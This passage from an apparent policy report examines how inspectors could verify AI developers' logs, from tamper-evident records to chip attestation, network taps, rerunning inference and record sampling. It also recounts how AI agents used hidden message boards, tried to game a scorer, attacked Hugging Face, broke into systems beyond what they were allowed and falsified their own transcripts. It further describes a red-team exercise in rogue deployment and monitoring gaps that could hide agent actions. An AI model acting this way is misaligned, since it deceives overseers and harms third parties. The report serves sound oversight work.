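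Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation on the gateway that an agent's actions pass through, so that an inspector would not have to rely on the operator's word that the recorder was on. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen key or a route around the gateway would defeat it.

Nvidia sells AI chips with attestation as part of what it calls Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart think attestation could show that the model in a safety test is the one the developer trained or released, which would fix a serious weakness of test results. But they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign false statements in the chip's name.

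Attestation also has a political problem. Naci Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. To rely on an American chip, a Chinese inspector would have to believe that no American agency had influenced it, and an American inspector would face the same problem with a Chinese chip. I expect attestation to work best for a national authority dealing with a fairly cooperative company, which is a much easier case than a treaty between rivals.

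Replacing the chips could help, but it would be very expensive. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that security features inside the chips could eventually give the most detailed view of how a developer uses the chips. But they warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips first, and that nobody has yet solved how to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

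### Monitoring devices on network links

An inspector can also record the data centre's traffic independently. Most of this traffic travels as light through optical fibres, and a simple splitter can send part of the light to a second device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing such devices on every link between the data centre and the outside world. Each device would hash the traffic and pass only the hashes to the inspector, and the developer would store the traffic itself.

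Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the developer would have to submit the matching traffic data to a separate, protected facility. Computers there would check the data against the declared work without showing the data to the inspector. The inspector would learn of a discrepancy if the developer could not produce matching data, or if its declared jobs did not account for the data it submitted.

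The developer also needs protection, because a monitoring device would be a good place to hide a spying tool. Under the proposal, a second splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The developer can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that no other data is leaving the site.

The scheme depends on physical security, since traffic over a cable or radio link that bypasses the device would go unrecorded. It also requires the developer to store all the hashed traffic for as long as the agreement specifies. Because the devices sit at the boundary, they would not directly reveal a secret training run inside, but they would make it hard to get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues also want the device to rewrite certain technical fields and timings in which a sender could hide information, although they do not claim to control what customers put in their prompts.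 They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far the device exists only as a design.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a test of the most demanding part of the check, hashing everything on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when the data came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind with the smallest packets. A specialised network card, which would have taken up less room, reached only about 162 gigabits a second. On these results, a data centre would need roughly one server for every link. Links inside AI data centres already run at up to 800 gigabits a second, with 1,600-gigabit links arriving in 2026.

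The fastest methods that Amodo Design tested also use a secret key. If only the inspector has the key, the developer cannot forge a hash, but it also cannot recalculate one, which the proposal by Cankaya and colleagues requires. The one method tested without a key reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

Better hardware for this probably exists. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that stock-trading networks already use programmable chips to process and time-stamp traffic at 800 gigabits a second or more, and that manufacturers sell optical splitters in large numbers.

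Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder alternative, in which inspectors would limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips instead of reading traffic. In their example, 128 chips have fast links among themselves and a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text answers to customers, but not the far larger volume of data that the chips would have to exchange with other groups to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

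### Repeating recorded work

An inspector can check whether a record is true most directly by repeating the work it describes. If a log entry gives the model, the prompt and the answer, the inspector can run the same prompt on the same model and compare the answers.

A model's answers to the same prompt often differ even when everyone is honest. Chips round their results after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received one prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

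*DiFR* deals with this by comparing the answers token by token. The provider and the inspector use the same random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, and the inspector runs the model on the recorded answer to predict each token in turn. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With only 300 tokens, the researchers could distinguish the correct model almost perfectly from a version compressed to save money. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the inspector and provider used different chips, a slight increase in one model's randomness setting was difficult to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences.

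*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of these differences are predictable. Results agreed to the last bit when Cankaya held five things constant: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on a small model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values without error.

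An international body should therefore request all five details explicitly, because an ordinary usage log, with the time, user, prompt and answer, does not contain all of them. A developer could record them with almost no extra work, since only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment. Without them, the inspector would have to accept approximate matches, which could let small deviations go unnoticed.

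The results cover the use of finished models on Nvidia chips. Training is harder to repeat exactly because several common training programs add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya reports, however, that developers of advanced models already prefer alternatives that avoid this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The method divides the recorded work into blocks that a protected part of a computer can repeat separately. Matching hashes show that a block's data are intact, and numerical results that agree within a set tolerance show that the calculation was right.

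An inspector can rerun an agent's model on the recorded inputs to confirm that it would have taken the recorded actions, but this does not show that the inputs were genuine. If a transcript includes a web page that the agent visited in May, the page may have changed by December, and the inspector would need a network record or the website's own logs to check the recorded copy.

Zero-knowledge proofs may one day let inspectors check a calculation without rerunning it. Such a proof can show that someone did the calculation correctly without revealing the data, but producing one is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that, with one such system, a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would require 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

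### How many records to check

Inspectors don't need to repeat all of a developer's work. Suppose that a share f of the records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − f, so n randomly chosen records are all true with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 100 checks give a 63% chance of finding one. A 95% chance takes 299 checks, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. More generally, if a small fraction f of the records is false, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/f checks.

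| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 299 checks work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand. This makes sampling practical even for the largest services. Cankaya considers 3,200 checks a day, which would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if they made up 0.1% of the total. He estimates that the basic arithmetic would occupy about three server processors, and that reproducing the chips' rounding would multiply that by at least ten. Longer texts and more checks would raise the number into the thousands, which is still very little computing power compared with that of a large data centre.

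Sampling is much worse at finding events that happened only a few times. An inspector would have to read about 55,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six incidents.

The chance of finding a forbidden training run also depends on whether the inspector samples jobs or chip-hours. The run could be one job among 100,000, so a random sample of jobs would almost certainly miss it. But a large run uses a lot of chip time. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips over 90 days, a run at the EU's threshold took up about 32% of the available chip-hours. If the inspector picks eight chip-hours at random and checks what the chip was doing in each, there is a 95% chance that at least one belongs to that run.

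These figures hold only if the choice is random, the check is reliable and the list is complete. The developer must not be able to predict which records will be chosen, and it may worry that an inspector will pick records for their commercial value, so both sides can contribute to the draw. Each side chooses a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them to select the records. The developer has to seal its log before the draw.

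An unreliable check can miss false records and flag honest ones. If it recognises only half of the false records it examines, the inspector needs 598 checks instead of 299. More checks also make false alarms more likely. If the check wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% with 299 checks and 96% with 3,200. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI workflows whose results vary between runs, the limiting factor is where the inspector draws the line between a match and a mismatch.

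In his working draft, Cankaya notes that a mismatch found when checking logs might come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flips a single bit, or from checking software that misjudges an unusual case. A cheat could blame a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy an agreement between states that already suspect each other. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual causes of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a series of steps, each with more disclosure than the last. The steps would end in a finding that the mismatch was either an error or deliberate.

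He also argues that inspectors do not need to make cheating impossible. A state that wants to remain in good standing must avoid detection every time, so a moderate chance of discovery may deter it if the consequences are serious enough. This seems reasonable for a violation that takes months of repeated false entries, but less so if one short violation could bring a decisive advantage.

### Looking for missing records

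No sample can include an entry that nobody wrote. To find gaps, inspectors have to compare the whole log with something physical.

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors with access to a data centre could immediately begin counting its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This would give them a reliable total of chip-hours for compute accounting. The count would cover only the sites they know about, so they would also have to track chips from the factory to look for undeclared sites.

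Electricity readings can show whether chips that the log lists as idle were in fact idle. If the log lists 3,000 of 10,000 chips as switched off for a week but the meter shows nearly full load, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy. The inspector should use a separate meter, or one with signed readings, because otherwise the comparison is only between two of the developer's own records.

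Small discrepancies are hard to interpret because power use varies with the type of work, the cooling and the condition of the equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10% error in estimating computing work from the power draw of Nvidia's H100 chips. For a cluster of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, a 10% error is 2.2 million chip-hours, which is less than a third of what a run at the EU's threshold needs, but the combined error across four such clusters could hide a whole run.

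The logs may be false even when the totals agree, because a developer could account for unexplained time by overstating how long its declared jobs took. The inspector therefore has to know how much computing each job should have needed. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, along with designing suitable sensors and detecting code or data written to make a false record look plausible. Repeating part of a job would help, because the inspector could measure how long it takes.

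### What is ready to use

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it helps to detect | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes | In wide use for website certificates, prototypes for AI agents |
| Attestation by chips | Records from altered software | On sale, but doubtful against a determined state |
| Monitoring devices on network links | Missing or false records of traffic | Parts on sale and hashing tested, complete device only proposed |
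| Repeating answers to prompts | False records of model use | Working research software, pilot under way |
| Repeating training | False records of training | Research |
| Counting chips | Missing records | Possible now, if inspectors have access |
| Comparing logs with electricity use | Missing records | Test under way, accuracy target not yet confirmed |

Two pilot projects aim to combine these parts. One, described in Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, connects network monitoring with the *DiFR* method on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The other is a testbed run by Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification technology. It uses two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its machines. The equipment will be used to check where the chips are, which model they have loaded, and whether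 their power use and network traffic match a signed list of jobs.

The institute's specialists will attack the system. Lucid does not see their plans in advance and has agreed that the results will be published, including failures. These terms matter because a company has an interest in reporting that its product works, and because most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which nobody was trying to cheat. Lucid reports that an assessment by Amodo rated several necessary parts of the field as behind schedule, including the security of the computers that repeat the work and methods for proving that a monitoring device is installed correctly. According to the same assessment, hostile testing of repeated computation had not begun.

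Lucid expects the project to take 18 months and says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. The project's 16 chips are a tiny fraction of those in a large AI data centre, and Lucid does not yet know how to expand the system to 100,000 chips. It thinks the greatest difficulties are the number of devices a site that size would need and making sure each one is properly installed.

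## What outside investigators learned inside AI companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders read its private records of the attack on Hugging Face. They worked from transcripts the company gave them, a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another, and conversations with staff. Their published account is the best evidence so far of how much an outsider can learn from a developer's logs, partly because they say plainly what they could not establish.

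The incident began in early July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Many received an exercise that happened to be impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server. Together they tried to learn how the scoring program worked, and on 11 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find information about the program there. According to METR, the program never made the check they were trying to get around.

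### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, where he is chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises themselves had encouraged the behaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the last. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

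OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator rights on the shared server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But by OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they got further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not pursue either matter. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which has since become a legal dispute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

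METR took no fee but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of it that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

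### Finding the missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also handed over 1.2 million entries from the server used as the main message board. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators used the board as a second record to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent that wrote the message for only three of those.

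Three out of 15 is a small sample, and by itself is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for authors the search missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied the 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the address that agents used to reach the board. This brought the total to about 1,300 different transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team matched 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR estimates that the final collection contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

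The fuller data changed the findings as well as the totals. After the second visit, the investigators still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. That finding is among the most important for anyone who relies on such records, and the investigators would have missed it if they had accepted the first set of data.

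The test could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because both the message sample and the search for transcripts started from that board. The investigators did find agents exchanging files through outside services, but they think this was a small part of the communication.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and an estimated 700 joined the attack, based on an AI model's classification of the transcripts. According to the AI analysis, 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour were interested in the scorer. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then took part anyway. The investigators found three to six agents that briefly considered warning a human, but none did. Hugging Face's own records could hardly have revealed any of this, since they show what reached its systems, not what the agents intended. They were still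 useful as a check, because the transcripts agree with the company's account that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

### False entries and unreliable readers

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries that did not match what the computer had done. The agents falsified these entries to convince the scorer that they had solved the exercise as intended. All the examples the investigators found were small and fairly obvious tests of the technique. More skilful falsification would have been harder to see, and the search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about from elsewhere.

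A tamper-evident log would not have helped, since these entries were false from the start. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' reasoning text remained genuine, and the agents meant to fool an automated scorer they imagined, rather than people. That is only mildly reassuring for an international body, which would probably use AI models to read transcripts, because agents could try to fool those models in the same way.

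Other records had gaps for more ordinary reasons. On 6 July, while repairing the first breach, OpenAI replaced the shared server with a new one. OpenAI says this erased every message on the old server, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Many later transcripts were missing parts because an agent's working environment had restarted. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them alter the board. The investigators think it unlikely that they did but could not rule it out.

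The transcripts did not give the time of each action. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover these times quickly, so the team estimated them from the points where a clock reading happened to appear in an agent's transcript. When the team hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds, but an estimate could be hours off where few times were known.

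The investigation's largest weakness was how the team read the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, and a person would need about 250 hours to read one of five million tokens, or nearly four million words. The team therefore gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and read selected passages by hand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read the results of some searches closely.

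The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

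The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, although it was one of the models under investigation and was running about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have caught it. The US agencies recommend a cross-check by a model from a different family, but this would be difficult to arrange on a developer's premises because a company is unlikely to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

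### How much control OpenAI had

OpenAI chose the period, negotiated the questions, selected the first transcripts, decided how long the investigators could stay and edited the result. A critic could reasonably object that the company under investigation set the terms. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the main model in the attack, a research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They had to take the company's word on several points, including that the transcripts were unredacted.

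The investigators got more access when they asked for it. On 3 August they proposed collecting a broader set of data. OpenAI at first preferred that they continue with the data they had, on the understanding that the published account would describe the gaps. After its own test confirmed how large the gaps were, it supplied most of what they wanted. It also raised their analysis limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. OpenAI's help in establishing that its first data were inadequate suggests that it was not concerned only with appearances.

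METR also argues that investigators should avoid giving companies a reason to keep the next incident to themselves. It admits that this concern influenced drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by the substance of its conclusions. The argument is good as long as disclosure is voluntary, since a company that expects a hostile report can decline to invite anyone. But it also means that the investigators' future access depended partly on how OpenAI felt about the result. Readers cannot judge how much this softened the text. Access widened a great deal, but only within the agreed questions and dates.

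### Reviews that did not wait for an incident

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had already run a broader pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one part of the exercise, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a malicious Claude. He looked for ways to avoid being caught while starting a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of the model running without permission.

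Unlike an incident investigation, an exercise with several companies lets a reviewer compare them. If four developers answer similar requests about the same month, the reviewer can see which of them provides less. The exercise also covers companies that have reported nothing. But the assessment window closed on 16 March, and OpenAI says its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, too late for the exercise to detect. A yearly or even half-yearly review would often be out of date in the same way.

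A second pilot ran inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They saw internal code and documentation and spoke with some technical staff, but they were always accompanied and had to use OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. An overseer who received the system's records might therefore have received an incomplete set without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

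OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. The reviewers had deeper access to OpenAI's systems than the Hugging Face team did, but could tell the public much less.

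### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow progress and offered to host independent evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. He spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

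Some researchers had wanted outside evaluators embedded in AI companies for a while. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has become an embedded evaluator itself, but the July incident supports it, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the attack.

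Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

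These terms appear to be the result of bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

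OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can receive source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints, depending on what each is studying. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own safety tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares its role to contract work.

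Apollo has published the most detail about the limits on its investigation. Its team of six will spend four months examining four agreed claims, including that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may approach, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

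| Review | People and time | Main limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | Seven questions, fixed dates, data supplied by OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | 2 people, 3 weeks | Escorted visits, some technical staff | Broad summary only |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, from October | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
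| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Redactions, with conditions on using what employees say |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak with more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. He is right, judging by the published terms, since few employees need permission to discuss their work with a colleague. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, though with only one organisation so far.

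It is too early to compare the two programmes by their results. Apollo has not announced when its work will start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits METR to publishing its risk assessments. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports over the previous year, before it had this level of access.

### What an international body could copy

An international body could adopt the investigators' test for missing transcripts with few changes. It would ask for two records of the same events from different systems, draw a random sample from one and look for the matching entries in the other. It should also choose the search rule itself. A request for every transcript involving a certain server between two dates is much easier to check than a request for relevant transcripts.

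The gaps in the July records support the US agencies' advice to preserve evidence and time-stamp logs. The developer should also keep the model available for questioning under secure conditions. The body would need its own computing budget, because a company that supplies the credits and sets the rate limit can decide how thorough the analysis will be. It should also insist on returning, since the first visit produced the least reliable findings.

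Much of the cooperation would be harder to reproduce. OpenAI invited the investigators when the attack was already public and an independent account could help restore trust. It would have less reason to invite anyone to investigate an incident that outsiders didn't know about, and national law determines whether it would have to report one. The companies also chose their reviewers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR's team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic would worry much more about an inspector from a country with competing developers. All the companies in these exercises are American, so the exercises provide no evidence about access to Chinese labs.

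In July, the agents falsified records, and the company helped find out what they had done. A body that suspected the company itself could not rely on the same method, because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board. A dishonest developer could have removed the same events from both. The investigators would then have found an author for nearly every remaining message and concluded that little was missing. To guard against this, at least one of the two records has to come from a source the developer does not control, such as the victim's logs or a device on the network.

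When a company is willing to cooperate after an incident, an international body may not need to send its own investigators. METR and Redwood have written a nonpublic 61-page account of OpenAI's monitoring system. Future contracts between developers and evaluators could name the international body as a confidential recipient of the full version of such reports. The developer would have to agree but would not have to admit anyone new to its offices.

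## How authorities obtain records from developers

METR and Redwood saw OpenAI's records because the company invited them. A law may let public authorities order a developer to hand over records, or require the developer to report certain incidents without being asked. Where no such law applies, authorities can make a voluntary agreement with the developer. An international body would probably receive much of its information through these authorities, so its knowledge would depend on what they can ask for, how quickly they get an answer and what happens if a company refuses.

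### Orders from the EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed powers so far to demand information from developers. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties and has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

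The Office prefers to start with talks. In its guidance for developers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The mildest formal power is the request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to write, and any further information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and list the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The Act does not fix the deadline, so the Commission chooses one each time. A developer's lawyers may send the reply, but the developer remains responsible for it.

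The penalty for incomplete answers is especially useful to an overseer because it makes leaving out a training run an offence in itself, though the Commission would still have to find the omission.

If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation when the Office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

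The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows this access to include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that recorded the test questions could train its next model to answer them. But without logging, the developer will have no record of its own to consult if the two sides later disagree about what happened during the evaluation.

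The regulation also allows the Commission to receive information in real time or near real time through a direct connection between computers. The Commission decides how this works and for how long, though it may first invite the developer to suggest another method. In principle, it could receive monitoring data continuously, but the regulation does not list any data that a developer must supply this way.

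The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider their independence, including any contracts with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an appointment. This could count against METR and Apollo, whose inside knowledge of the labs comes from agreements with them, but it does not automatically disqualify them. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as a member.

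The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses information or access. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement, which a company about to launch an important product might fear more than the fine.

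Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials enter a company's offices and copy its files. Article 92 gives them access to the model and the systems around it, but they would mostly have to request training logs, scheduler records and incident files under Article 91, and the company would do the searching. Even a cooperative company can miss a lot, as OpenAI did when it first selected transcripts for its outside investigators. The Commission could adopt the investigators' remedy of using precise search rules and a second record for comparison.

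The European Commission's AI Office would need enough staff to use its powers. Before they took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

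### Reports that developers owe without a request

Much of what the Office receives comes through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

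Signatories must give the Office a "model report" before they put a model on the market. In *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm BCLP explains that the report covers how the company identified and analysed the systemic risks and what it did to reduce them. An international body that received such reports from every developer could compare how they had tested for the same danger. But the report is a developer's account of its own work, and it is required only before a model goes on the market, so this rule would not have required one for the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

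### The first requests

The European Commission first used its enforcement powers three weeks after it got them, when it requested information from AI developers. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but the earlier date must be closer, because the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August.

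The European Commission sent questions to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. It sent more than 30 companies a separate set of questions about copyright and summaries of training data.

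It is not entirely clear how binding the August requests were. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when the Office supervises certain AI systems, as opposed to models, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a false answer. For models, however, the developer is legally obliged to answer, because the Act says it "shall supply" the information and allows a fine if it does not. Euractiv adds that the Commission would send a second request before fining a developer that did not answer.

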